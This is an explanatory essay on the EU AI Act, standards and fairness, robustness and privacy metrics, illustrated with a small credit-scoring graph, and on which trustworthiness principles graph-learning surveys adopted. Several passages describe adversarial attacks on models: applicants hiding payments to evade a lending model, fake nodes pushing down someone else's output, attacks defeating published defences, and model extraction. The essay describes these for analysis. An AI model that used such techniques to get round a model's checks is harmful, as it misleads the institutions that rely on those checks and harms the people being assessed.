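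Article 15 raises a similar problem. It requires providers to protect their systems from "unauthorised third parties" who try to alter the outputs, and names data poisoning and evasion among the threats. If D starts paying E and F in cash, two edges disappear and D gets the loan. D has not broken into anything or submitted a false document. A lender could reasonably treat this as evasion, or argue that D has only changed how D pays people.

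### Which uses of the graph are high-risk

The law classifies a system by its purpose, so the same six applicants and seven edges can fall under different rules.

| Use of the graph | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring people who apply for loans | Yes | Annex III lists assessing people's creditworthiness |
| Detecting financial fraud | No | The same entry exempts it |
| Scoring companies that apply for loans | No | The entry covers only natural persons |
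| Pricing the applicants' life or health insurance | Yes | Annex III lists it separately |

Providers of some Annex III systems can avoid the high-risk classification by showing that the system poses no significant risk. This exception does not apply to systems that profile individuals, so a lender that scores people cannot use it.

The fraud exemption matters for graph learning because fraud detection is one of its main uses in banking. A false accusation of fraud can hurt D more than a refused loan if the bank freezes D's account. Data protection and discrimination law still apply, but the duties in the table of articles do not. The exemption is also hard to apply when fraud detection feeds into credit scoring. For example, a fraud model might flag D because of D's payments to F, and the lender might then lower D's credit score. The fraud model would be helping to assess D's creditworthiness,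 and the lender would struggle to defend the exemption.

The lending model may also fall outside the Act's definition of an AI system, which does not cover software that only carries out rules written entirely by people. The model is a plain average with a fixed cut-off. A working GNN, which learns its weights from past loans, would almost certainly count as an AI system. D could therefore have fewer rights under the Act against the simpler model, even if both models refused D for the same reason.

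The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive bears more directly on whether a lender should use edges. Lenders must assess a consumer on relevant information about the consumer's own income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and may not use social networks as a source. D can argue that the scores of C, E and F are information about them, not about D. The lender can reply that the people D pays are part of D's financial circumstances. Payment records are not a social network in the ordinary sense, so the ban does not clearly resolve the dispute.

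### The new timetable

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The EU postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, as The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. The duties will apply to stand-alone systems, such as those for credit scoring, from 2 December 2027 instead of August 2026, and to systems inside regulated products from 2 August 2028, a year later than before. One of the Commission's main reasons for proposing the delay was that the technical standards were not ready.

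The amendment also widened the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This could help a lender test for unequal treatment. To compare approval rates between groups, the lender has to know who belongs to each one, and data protection law restricts the use of sensitive data such as ethnicity.

A system already in use before the deadline is mostly exempt from the new duties unless its design changes significantly. This leaves a gap for graph models, because new applicants and payments can change many of a model's outputs while its design stays the same, as happened when G arrived.

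### European standards

The EU relies on harmonised standards to define words such as "appropriate". The European Commission requests these standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations that work together on AI. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that it then reviews each published standard and lists it in the EU's Official Journal if the standard reflects the law accurately. Companies do not have to follow a listed standard, but those that do gain a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities assume they meet the duties the standard covers unless evidence shows otherwise.

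CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) introduces the first harmonised standard for the Act, a standard on quality management under Article 17. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It covers how a provider organises its work, including documentation and control throughout the system's life. Banks may gain little from it, because they can already meet most of Article 17's requirements by complying with banking rules on internal governance.

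The standards closer to the model are unfinished. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, went out for comment in May 2026, with publication planned for January 2027. It is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding whether a technical or organisational measure achieves a given security goal. If it does, the lender will have a much firmer test than Article 15 provides. CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) also went out in May. Luxembourg's standards portal, Portail Qualité, lists 18 published standards from the responsible committee and 35 under development.

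CEN-CENELEC's draft logging standard, *prEN 18229-1*, reached the comment stage on 28 May 2026, more than 15 months late. Publication is planned for the end of May 2027. The quality management standard took three months to go from adoption to legal effect. If the logging standard takes as long, companies will have about three months to apply it before the December deadline.

CEN and CENELEC have tried to save time by skipping the final vote on a standard when the comment stage ends positively. They then deal with the comments in the next version (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If someone commented that a logging standard should cover a graph's edges, that change might therefore have to wait for the second edition.

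### International standards

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published several AI standards. One of them, ISO/IEC 24029, deals with the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, from 2021, gives an overview of testing methods, and its second, from 2023, covers formal methods, which can prove that a network's output stays within limits for every input in a stated range.

The company has to choose the range, and for a graph this choice can determine the result. Suppose the lender allows every credit score to change by up to 0.1. D's output can then rise from 0.375 to at most 0.475, so D's refusal is provably stable. If the range also includes the loss of any two edges, the proof fails, because deleting D–E and D–F gets D approved. The lender could publish the first result as evidence of robustness without mentioning the second.

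The technical report ISO/IEC TR 24027 (2021) describes sources of bias and ways to measure it, but does not set a general threshold for acceptable bias. ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, such as policies, assigned responsibilities and internal audits. Independent auditors can certify that an organisation meets these requirements. The certificate covers procedures, so the lender could obtain one and still refuse every applicant in D's group.

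### NIST's framework and its catalogue of attacks

NIST's risk framework is voluntary, and its contents may soon change. In July 2025 the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion, according to the web edition of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). Fairness may remain on the list of characteristics, but a lender that cites the framework in a specification should state which version it means.

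NIST has gone into much more detail on attacks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classify them by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. An applicant who hides payments, knowing exactly how the lending model works, carries out what they call a "white-box" evasion attack. They also describe defences and how often these have failed. In one case, researchers designed attacks that got past 13 published defences.

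The catalogue can help a lender turn "resists attacks" into a robustness requirement that specifies what a particular attacker can see and change. Vassilev and colleagues do not say how much resistance is enough, because the acceptable level of risk depends on the application.

Graphs are almost absent from this work. Vassilev and colleagues list six common types of data: images, text, audio, video, cybersecurity data and tables. Their chapter on predictive AI mentions graph neural networks only in a list of models from which researchers have inferred general facts about the training data, such as the share of people with a sensitive attribute.

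They say that their classification is independent of the type of data, and much of it carries over to graphs. But they describe evasion as an attacker altering the sample that the model is judging. In the lending graph, two fake applicants with scores of zero could each send A a payment. A's output would fall from 0.70 to 0.42 and the lender would refuse A, although nobody had changed A's own score. The category has to be broadened to cover changes to other people's records.

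The next edition is unlikely to make graphs more prominent. NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November and is taking comments until 18 December. The draft focuses on attacks against agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence. NIST has also replaced the previous edition's term "AI" with "SI", for super intelligence.

### Whether to leave the thresholds open

These instruments give the lender duties that an inspector can check, such as keeping logs for six months, assessing the effects on fundamental rights and letting staff override the model. But these checks mostly cover documents and procedures. For the model's behaviour, the lender usually has to choose the metric and the threshold itself, so it partly sets the standard it must meet.

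When the AI Act was still a proposal, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) argued in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that standards bodies, which are private organisations with little experience of fundamental rights, would do much of the real rule-making. Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2024) describe a dilemma in *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default under the European Union Artificial Intelligence Act*. If standards bodies decide what counts as fair, technical experts make moral choices without a democratic mandate, but if the bodies avoid the question, the decision falls to developers.

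Discrimination law provides the best argument for leaving thresholds open. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, found that European courts judge discrimination case by case and have no uniform statistical cut-off. A fixed number would replace a judge's assessment of the circumstances with a calculation. They propose a standard statistic that courts could use as evidence, but leave the verdict to the judge.

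The comparison with drinking water partly supports the defenders. A limit on lead works because a given amount of lead is about as harmful in one house as in another. Losing two edges may be trivial in a large payment network and decisive in a graph of six people, so one robustness threshold for all graph models would make little sense. But that doesn't justify letting the lender choose its own threshold in private after it has seen the results.

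Laux and colleagues suggest a compromise in which standards require minimum tests and public reporting, so that people with the legitimacy to make the moral choices have the information they need. The lender would have to publish the approval rate for each group and disclose that its model uses payment links. D would then have evidence for a complaint, but would still need a court or regulator willing to act on it.

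Even a well-chosen threshold needs to be checked repeatedly. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, building on Kurt Gödel's work on incompleteness, that supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security. Graph models also need repeated checks for a more ordinary reason: a new applicant can change the output for an existing one. Suppose the lender requires every approved applicant to have an output of at least 0.65, to keep approvals well clear of the cut-off. The model passes at first, with C lowest at 0.675. When G applies, C's output drops to 0.64, and the model, though unchanged, no longer meets the requirement.

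## How the principles became measurements for machine-learning models

The lender has to choose its own metrics, but it can draw on existing mathematical definitions of privacy, robustness and fairness. Computer scientists have developed these since the mid-2000s, mostly for unconnected records. To match that setting, suppose the lender ignores the edges and approves anyone whose own score is at least 0.5. Suppose also that A, B, C and D would repay a loan, while E and F would default.

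| Applicant | Group | Score | Decision | Would repay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | approve | yes |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | approve | yes |
| C | 1 | 0.4 | refuse | yes |
| D | 2 | 0.6 | approve | yes |
| E | 2 | 0.3 | refuse | no |
| F | 2 | 0.2 | refuse | no |

The lender is wrong only about C, so its ordinary error rate is one in six.

### Robustness: the worst case nearby

To measure robustness, researchers count a case as an error if any sufficiently small change to the input would lead to a wrong answer. The worst-case error of a model *f* is

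$$R_r(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert x' - x\rVert \le r} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x') \ne y\big]\Big]$$

where *x* is an input, *y* is its correct answer and *r* is the largest change allowed. The part in brackets is 1 if some altered input *x'* within distance *r* gets a wrong answer, and 0 otherwise. The symbol E means the average over all cases. With *r* = 0.15, the lender's worst-case error is two in six, since C is already an error and D's score could fall to 0.45. With *r* = 0.2 it is three in six, because E's score could rise to 0.5.

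Nobody can try every possible change to an image with thousands of pixels, so researchers find lower and upper bounds on the worst-case error. An attack searches for a harmful change, and each success proves an error. A certificate proves that no change within *r* alters the prediction. The worst-case error is at least the error rate that attacks find, and at most the share of cases without a certificate for the correct answer. A failed attack proves very little, as the 13 broken defences in NIST's catalogue had withstood their designers' own attacks.

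The definition assumes that inputs close together should get the same answer. This holds for photographs, where people barely notice a tiny change to every pixel and the correct answer stays the same. A fall of 0.15 in D's credit score is harder to interpret, and the formula does not distinguish between possible causes. If a clerk mistyped the score, the decision should not change, but if D has lost a job, perhaps it should.

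### Privacy: the effect of one record

Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced differential privacy in 2006. It is a property of the procedure that publishes something about a dataset, such as a statistic or a trained model. Two datasets are neighbouring if they differ by one record. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all neighbouring datasets *X* and *X'* and every set *S* of possible outputs,

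$$\Pr[M(X) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(X') \in S] + \delta$$

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any output. The number δ is a small allowance for exceptions, usually far below one divided by the number of records.

Suppose the lender publishes how many applicants scored below 0.5. The true count is three, or two without C. The lender adds random noise to the count, drawn from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, and sets the distribution's width to 1/ε. If ε is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) and δ is 0, C's record can at most double or halve the probability of any published result. An exact figure gives no such protection, which is why A could work out C's score from an average.

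Developers can train a model in a similar way. At each step they calculate how each record would change the model's weights, shrink any change above a fixed size, sum the changes and add noise. Privacy losses accumulate over the steps. In the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up, so two steps that each allow a factor of 2 together allow a factor of 4.

Differential privacy protects each record, so it protects a person equally well only if that person has one record. If C has three, the factor of 2 becomes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. The guarantee also does not cover what a model reveals through general patterns. A lender could learn from other people's records that a certain spending habit often precedes default, then draw conclusions about someone whose data it never used in training. The EU's expert group counted such inferences as a privacy concern, so a model can satisfy differential privacy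 and still fall short of the guideline.

### Four definitions of fairness

In the formulas below, *G* is a person's group, *Ŷ* = 1 means the lender approves the loan, and *Y* = 1 means the person would repay it.

**Demographic parity** means that the groups have equal approval rates:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid G=2)$$

The lender approves two of three people in group 1 and one of three in group 2, so it fails.

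**Equal opportunity**, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016, applies the same comparison only to people who would repay:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=1) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, G=2)$$

The lender approves two of the three good borrowers in group 1 and the only one in group 2, so it fails this metric too. The same six decisions that were unfair to group 2 on the other metric are unfair to group 1 on this one.

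**Individual fairness** means that similar people get similar treatment. If *f(x)* is the probability that the lender approves an applicant with features *x*, and *d* measures how different two applicants are, then for every pair

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L \cdot d(x, x')$$

where *L* sets how strict the rule is. C and D differ by 0.2 in score, but D is certain of a loan and C is certain of a refusal, so the lender passes only if *L* is at least 5. If it instead approved each person with a probability equal to their score, it would pass with *L* = 1. It would also give F, who would default, a one-in-five chance of a loan.

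**Counterfactual fairness**, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), means that a person would have had the same chance of approval if they had belonged to the other group:

$$P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g}=1 \mid X=x, G=g) = P(\hat{Y}_{G \leftarrow g'}=1 \mid X=x, G=g)$$

The arrow means that the group is set to that value and everything it influences changes accordingly. Suppose past discrimination lowered every score in group 2 by 0.2. As a member of group 1, E would have scored 0.5 and got the loan, so the decision about E fails the test. This result depends on the 0.2, which comes from a theory of cause and effect that the lender's data alone can't confirm.

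Auditors who estimate group rates from a sample usually assume that the applicants are independent. Suppose they find approval rates of 60% and 50% in two groups of 100 people. The standard error of the difference, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is about 7 percentage points, so the gap could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 people in each group, the standard error is about 2 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation. If the applicants' outcomes are correlated, this calculation makes the difference look more certain than it is. Equal opportunity is also hard to measure because a real lender would never find out that C, whom it refused, would have repaid.

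### Accountability: documents, audits and claims

Accountability has no comparable formula, so researchers have proposed kinds of evidence for it, such as standard documentation. A model card describes what a model is for and how well it performs, often for separate groups of people. A datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains.

Another is the internal audit, which Raji and colleagues developed in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020). Before release, a company's own auditors check the model against the company's declared principles. They set the scope, map the people and systems involved, collect documents, test the model and decide what to do about the risks. Auditors at the lender would record the approval rates of 67% and 33% and ask who had judged the gap acceptable.

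*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020) concentrates on claims that outsiders can check. "Our model is fair" is too vague to check, but "On 1 March, approval rates in the two groups differed by less than five percentage points" is specific enough. The paper recommends ten mechanisms to support checkable claims, including third-party audits, rewards for people who find bias, and secure hardware.

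All of this works best when the developer controls the data and the model. A lender that buys its credit scores from another company can document only its own part. Public bodies have the same problem. According to *Beyond accuracy* (2026), the UK government's transparency template lets them leave the model specification blank for some off-the-shelf models.

### Mapping a whole law to tests

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, tried to turn the entire AI Act into tests for large language models. They started from six of the principles in the Act's preamble and left out accountability, which the Act names there but does not define. For each principle, they collected the legal duties, translated them into technical requirements and looked for existing benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Sentences have no obvious equivalent of the distance *r*, so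 they tested robustness by altering exam questions with spelling mistakes, dialect and paraphrase. They converted every result to a score between 0 and 1 and took simple averages.

They ran up to 23 benchmarks on 12 models, all of which newer ones have since replaced. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, and no model met all the requirements. The gaps in the tests may matter more than the scores:

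- For human oversight, the researchers found no technical requirement that applied to a model on its own.
- For explainability and corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome), they found requirements but no usable benchmark.
- For privacy, every model got a perfect score. The researchers could not see most of the training data, so they could only check whether the models had memorised particular personal details from a public dataset. They consider the test largely ineffective.
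- For traceability, every model scored zero because none came with a built-in watermark to identify its text.

The averages also depend on the grouping. Using the same answers, the model Yi-34B scored slightly higher than Mixtral-8x7B when the researchers averaged by principle (0.75 to 0.74), but slightly lower when they averaged by technical requirement (0.68 to 0.69).

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) produced a broader mapping for high-risk systems of any type, which would include the lender's. They added four requirements from the Act, such as risk management and record-keeping, to the seven from the EU guidelines, and derived 66 checks. They class only 13 of these as tests of a system's behaviour or properties, and the other 53 as controls, which concern procedures, documents and safeguards.

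| Requirement | Checks | Of which tests |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | 7 | 5 |
| Privacy and data governance | 9 | 1 |
| Fairness | 5 | 2 |
| Accountability | 5 | 0 |
| Human oversight | 7 | 0 |

The mapping's only privacy test is whether the data are encrypted, and it does not include differential privacy. Some of its tests check the company's practices rather than the model. For example, an assessor verifies that the company applies fairness metrics to protected groups, but the mapping does not specify which metrics to use or what result is acceptable. Buscemi and colleagues tried the mapping on a system that detects cyberattacks on Scania's vehicles, where the check for bias in the data became a check that the different attacks were evenly represented. This check is sensible engineering but has little to do with discrimination against people.

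Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, started from existing benchmarks rather than from the rules. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six benchmarks by the risks listed in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. None concerned evading human oversight or self-replication. All six benchmarks consisted of questions, which are poorly suited to testing what a system does when it acts on its own.

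Models scored much lower on a later benchmark than on COMPL-AI. The research foundation Aithos tested 12 models against European rules in May 2026, and the best, Claude Opus 4.1, complied in about 54% of cases, ActuIA reports. The two benchmarks used different tests and models, so the lower scores don't show that models got worse. But a buyer would get a very different impression of how close AI is to compliance depending on which results they saw.

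### Whether principles determine metrics

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains why such choices cannot simply be read off the guidelines. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Principles rely on concepts such as fairness, which have several reasonable but conflicting meanings.
2. To turn a principle into a requirement, someone has to choose a meaning and fit it to a particular use. That choice is itself a moral decision.
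3. Agreement on the principle does not justify the choices that come after it.
4. So each step from principle to requirement needs its own justification.

The lender has to make this kind of moral choice between demographic parity and equal opportunity. Practitioners notice the problem too. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) cites a review in which 255 studies reported difficulties complying with regulations, and 96 of them listed the rules' abstractness as one.

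Doctors work with principles that are just as vague, but Mittelstadt argues that medicine has supports which AI development lacks: a shared aim (the patient's health), a long professional history, tested methods for applying principles, and legal penalties for negligence. The AI Act will supply some legal penalties, but it does not give the lender and D a shared aim. *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* defends the use of principles but concedes that they make a weak starting point for explicit rules.

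A more practical reply accepts the argument and concentrates on step 4. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) treats the choice of metrics and weights as depending on the context and the designer, and proposes that developers declare and justify their choice in a standard format. Regulators could then compare companies and notice when one changes its metric. The declaration should include the pass mark. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of common compliance gaps, lists the practice of reporting only that a model is "better than baseline", which gives no minimum standard. This reply seems right but incomplete, because developers could still declare a bad choice.

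### Whether the metric measures the concept

A lender that has chosen a definition of fairness can still measure it badly. Jacobs and Wallach (2019) note in *Measurement and Fairness* that many things people want to measure, such as a patient's need for care, cannot be observed directly. Developers therefore measure something observable instead and make assumptions about how the two are related. If those assumptions are wrong, a model can predict the substitute accurately and still fail at its real task.

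Their clearest example is a US healthcare model that selected patients for extra care. Its developers used the cost of care as a measure of need. Black patients had often received less care for the same illness, so their care had cost less, and the model underestimated their needs. Only 18% of the patients it selected were Black. A test of how well the model predicted costs would not have revealed the problem.

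Jacobs and Wallach propose two kinds of check. Reliability means that repeated measurements agree if nothing has changed. One experienced New York teacher scored 6 out of 100 for effectiveness in one year and 96 the next, which casts doubt on the formula more than on the teacher. Validity means that the number captures the right thing, and they divide it into seven parts:

- Does the measurement look plausible?
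- Does it cover the whole concept?
- Does it agree with other good measurements of the concept?
- Does it pick up something else by mistake?
- Does it predict related facts?
- Does it support what researchers already know about the concept?
- What happens when people use it?

COMPL-AI's measure of interpretability covers only part of the concept. Guldimann and colleagues used calibration, which means that answers a model gives with 80% confidence should be right 80% of the time. This shows users when to trust an answer but not how the model reached it, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

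The objection should not rule out every imperfect metric, because Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree, and researchers can use their list to improve a metric. *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) does this for a measure of gender bias in search rankings, though it leaves part of the work, including the consequences of using the measure, for later. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the same ideas to language models that grade other models. Prandi and colleagues similarly used a language model to sort their questions, and checked it against people's labels for a sample of 597.

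### Fairness metrics that conflict

Some fairness metrics can't all be satisfied at once. The best-known dispute concerns COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Its maker replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017) and Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved that, outside special cases, no method can equalise both measures if the groups reoffend at different rates.

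The same conflict arises in lending. Take two groups of 100 applicants, in which 60 and 20 people would repay:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 48 | 16 |
| Approved, would default | 12 | 4 |
| Share of good borrowers approved | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of approved people who repay | 48/60 = 80% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Share of defaulters approved | 12/40 = 30% | 4/80 = 5% |

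The first two percentages match, but a person who would default is six times as likely to get a loan in group 1 as in group 2. The lender could raise group 2's approval rate for such applicants to 30% by approving 24 of them. Then only 16 of group 2's 40 approved applicants would repay, or 40%, compared with 80% in group 1.

Simple counting explains why. Let *p* be the share of a group that would repay, *t* the share of good borrowers approved and *v* the share of approved people who repay. For each approved person who repays, (1 − *v*)/*v* approved people default. The share of defaulters approved is therefore

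$$\frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-v}{v} \cdot t$$

If *t* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* differs, the result must differ too, unless the lender approves no defaulters (*v* = 1) or no good borrowers (*t* = 0).

The lender could ask for approximate equality instead. This helps when the groups have similar repayment rates. With rates of 52% and 50%, and *t* and *v* still at 80%, the lender would approve 21.7% of defaulters in the first group and 20% in the second. It doesn't help when the rates are 60% and 20%. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that their conditions can all approximately hold only if the groups' rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

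Jacobs and Wallach reply that the COMPAS dispute was about values, not mathematics. One side wanted equal error rates and the other wanted ratings that mean the same thing for everyone, and the proof shows only that a court has to choose between them. They worry that presenting the choice as a technical one hides it from the defendants it affects.

The repayment rates may also be wrong. A lender sees repayment only among people it approved, perhaps on terms that made default more likely for one group. The proof holds for whatever rates the lender enters, including rates that past discrimination helped produce. Similarly, COMPAS's developers counted new arrests as reoffending, although police arrest some innocent people and miss some crimes.

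## Which principles graph researchers took over and which they left out

In April and May 2022, three groups of researchers each published a survey of trustworthy graph learning. All three took privacy, explainability and some form of robustness from the guidelines as topics for graph researchers. None included human oversight, and they kept very little of the right to redress.

### How each group arrived at its list

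In a single paragraph, Dai and colleagues derive their list from the EU expert group's four principles. They set aside respect for human autonomy because they see it as a matter for human-computer interaction. They interpret prevention of harm as robustness and privacy, since a system should be technically sound and protected against malicious use. They keep fairness, meaning freedom from unfair bias, discrimination and stigma, and replace "explicability" with "explainability".

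Graph researchers adopted fairness without the right to contest a decision, and explicability without honest communication about what a system is for. Accountability, data governance and well-being are among the EU's seven requirements but not its four principles, so researchers who start from the principles can omit them unintentionally.

*Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) first sorts earlier work into guidelines, mechanisms and technology. The guidelines include the Chinese committee's eight principles and the Montréal Declaration's ten. The mechanisms include practices such as audit trails and payments to outsiders who find bias, and the technology group contains reviews of technical methods. The paper then keeps the six aspects most recognized in the technical literature: robustness, explainability, privacy, fairness, accountability and well-being. The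 guidelines therefore had little influence on the choice, which left out principles such as solidarity and democratic participation.

Graph researchers adopted the principle of well-being in a much narrower form. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the term can cover anything from ending poverty to creating value for shareholders, but they discuss only environmental well-being because technical researchers have mostly explored that part. They measure it by efficiency: the time a prediction takes, the memory it uses, or the number of nodes a computer processes per joule of energy. A lending model could score very well on all of these measures while denying credit to an entire town.

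The same six aspects appear in an earlier survey of AI in general, *Trustworthy AI* (2021), in which Liu, Wang and colleagues chose six dimensions that researchers had already studied extensively. They considered human agency and oversight just as important, but left it for later because few papers existed on it, especially on computational methods. Dai and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both cite this survey, and Jiliang Tang co-wrote both it and the survey by Dai and colleagues. Because the surveys are not independent, the similarity between their lists is weaker evidence of a consensus than it appears to be.

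Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Trustworthy Graph Learning*, motivate their work with laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which they say push companies towards privacy, explainability and fairness. Their own list of principles is accuracy, reliability, explainability and privacy. Fairness comes up mainly as an example of distribution shift, where the data a model is used on differs from its training data. For instance, both may contain the same groups but in different proportions.

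That covers only some unfairness. If past discrimination had lowered the scores of everyone in D's group in both the training data and the new applications, there would be no shift to detect, and a lender that trained on a graph with exactly the right proportions could still refuse them all.

### What remained of the seven requirements

| EU requirement | Dai and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
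|---|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Dropped | Left for future work | Dropped |
| Technical robustness and safety | Narrowed to attacks | Narrowed, mostly to attacks | Mostly kept: errors in the data, distribution shift, attacks and accuracy |
| Privacy and data governance | Narrowed to leaks | Narrowed to leaks | Narrowed to leaks and joint training, with data quality under reliability |
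| Transparency | Narrowed to explaining predictions | Narrowed to explaining predictions | Narrowed to explaining predictions |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Narrowed to bias | Narrowed to bias | Narrowed to a kind of distribution shift |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Dropped | Narrowed to efficiency | Dropped |
| Accountability | Dropped | Narrowed to detecting faults | Dropped |

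No requirement appears in full in all three surveys. Wu and colleagues come closest to covering robustness in full. For the lender, their three threats would be a payment recorded against the wrong person, a recession that changes who pays whom, and an applicant who hides payments. The other two groups concentrate on the last of these. Zhang and colleagues justify this on the grounds that random failures often do less damage than deliberate attacks.

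The omissions are easiest to see in the smaller parts of each requirement. The European Commission's summary asks developers to involve the people concerned throughout a system's life, and none of the three lists includes this. The summary also says people should know when they are dealing with an AI system, but a lender could explain every prediction to its own staff without telling D that a model was involved. The lists also omit rules on who may look at the payment records, a central part of data governance. Redress appears only in Zhang and colleagues' discussion of accountability, as an aim that few researchers have pursued.

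All three groups also extend privacy to the model itself, which the guidelines did not require. Dai and colleagues, for example, class model extraction as a privacy attack, in which someone sends a model many queries and uses the answers to build a copy. Zhang and colleagues describe model parameters as the owner's confidential information and discuss the theft of recommendation models as a commercial loss.

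If the lender had hidden the formula, A could not have worked out C's credit score, but D would not have learned that other people's scores counted against D. The guidelines concern C and D, whereas a definition that includes the model also protects the lender.

Wu and colleagues' privacy section also starts from a commercial problem. Companies hold separate pieces of the same graph, and privacy law makes it hard to combine them. In one example, a bank knows people's deposits and loans, and an online shop knows what the same people buy. Federated learning lets the two train a credit model together while each keeps its raw data. This respects privacy in the sense of secrecy. But if privacy means that information should stay in the setting where people shared it, the customers have lost some, because their shopping now affects their loans.

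### What is different about graphs

Zhang and colleagues also set out, aspect by aspect, how the research problem changes when the data form a graph.

| Aspect | Ordinary data, such as photographs | Graphs |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Changes can be as small as one likes | Changes are discrete: an edge is there or not |
| Explainability | An explanation highlights part of an image | An explanation consists of nodes, edges or a subgraph |
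| Privacy | The private object is one person's record | It can be a node, an edge or a whole graph |
| Fairness | Examples are usually independent | Examples depend on one another |
| Accountability | Standard performance measures | Measures that take account of the graph, such as the number of connections |
| Environmental well-being | Cost comes mainly from large models | Cost comes mainly from large, irregular data |

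The lender can check what happens if D's credit score falls by 0.01, but edges are discrete, so it can only add or remove a whole edge. Deleting D–F moves D's output from 0.375 to 0.433. With continuous inputs, researchers can calculate which direction of change does the most harm and follow it, but with edges they have to search through combinations or approximate. Six people have 15 possible edges between them, which gives 32,768 possible graphs. The credit scores are still continuous, so both kinds of change are possible in a graph.

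An explanation can take the form of a subgraph, which is a selection of nodes and the edges between them. An explanation of D's refusal might consist of D, E, F and the payments that connect D to the other two. Much of this explanation is therefore information about E and F, whereas an explanation that highlights a patch of a photograph would not usually reveal information about other people.

An edge in a graph can be private even when the data about each person is not. D and F might not mind people knowing their credit scores but still want to hide that D pays F every month. Protecting each person's own record doesn't hide these payments, because they are information about the pair.

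Zhang and colleagues discuss dependence between examples under fairness, where it requires new definitions, such as ones that use edges to decide which people count as similar. But dependence also matters for robustness and privacy, because other people's records affect each output.

**Graph-specific evaluation.** An average error rate can hide the effect of the number of links. The lender refused G, who had a score of 0.5 and one link, but it would approve a newcomer with the same score and no links. Reporting results separately by number of links would reveal this difference.

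**Scale.** Zhang and colleagues put Facebook's friendship graph at 2.9 billion people and more than 490 billion edges. A computer can process photographs in small, separate batches, but in a graph each round of message passing brings in data from more people. If everyone has 50 neighbours, two rounds can involve about 2,500 people and three rounds more than 100,000. In one study they cite, loading data took 74% of a GCN's training time.

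They add that these contrasts are only typical, since some fairness methods for ordinary data don't assume independence either. The list has a more serious limitation: it covers only the aspects they had already selected, so it doesn't explain what is peculiar to graphs about oversight, redress or consent.

### Whether being computable is a good reason

The case for the selection is fairly strong. A survey can only review methods that exist, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge a shortage of them. Guldimann and colleagues had the same problem with human oversight when they turned the AI Act into tests. Chapters by neural network specialists on how to run an appeals office would do little to help D. Zhang and colleagues also describe their framework as open and list respect for autonomy and controllability as future work.

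Dai and colleagues leave out autonomy because they assign it to another field, which is a weaker reason than the shortage of papers that Liu and colleagues cite. A shortage is temporary, but assigning the subject elsewhere suggests that graph researchers have nothing to contribute. The lending graph suggests that they do. The EU guidelines allow for a person to intervene in individual decisions. Suppose a loan officer reviews D's case, decides that the link to F is a clerical error and deletes it. D's output rises to 0.433, which is still a refusal, and F's output falls from 0.367 to 0.25, although the officer never opened F's file. Working out how far a correction should spread, and who should be told about it, is a problem in graph learning as much as in human-computer interaction.

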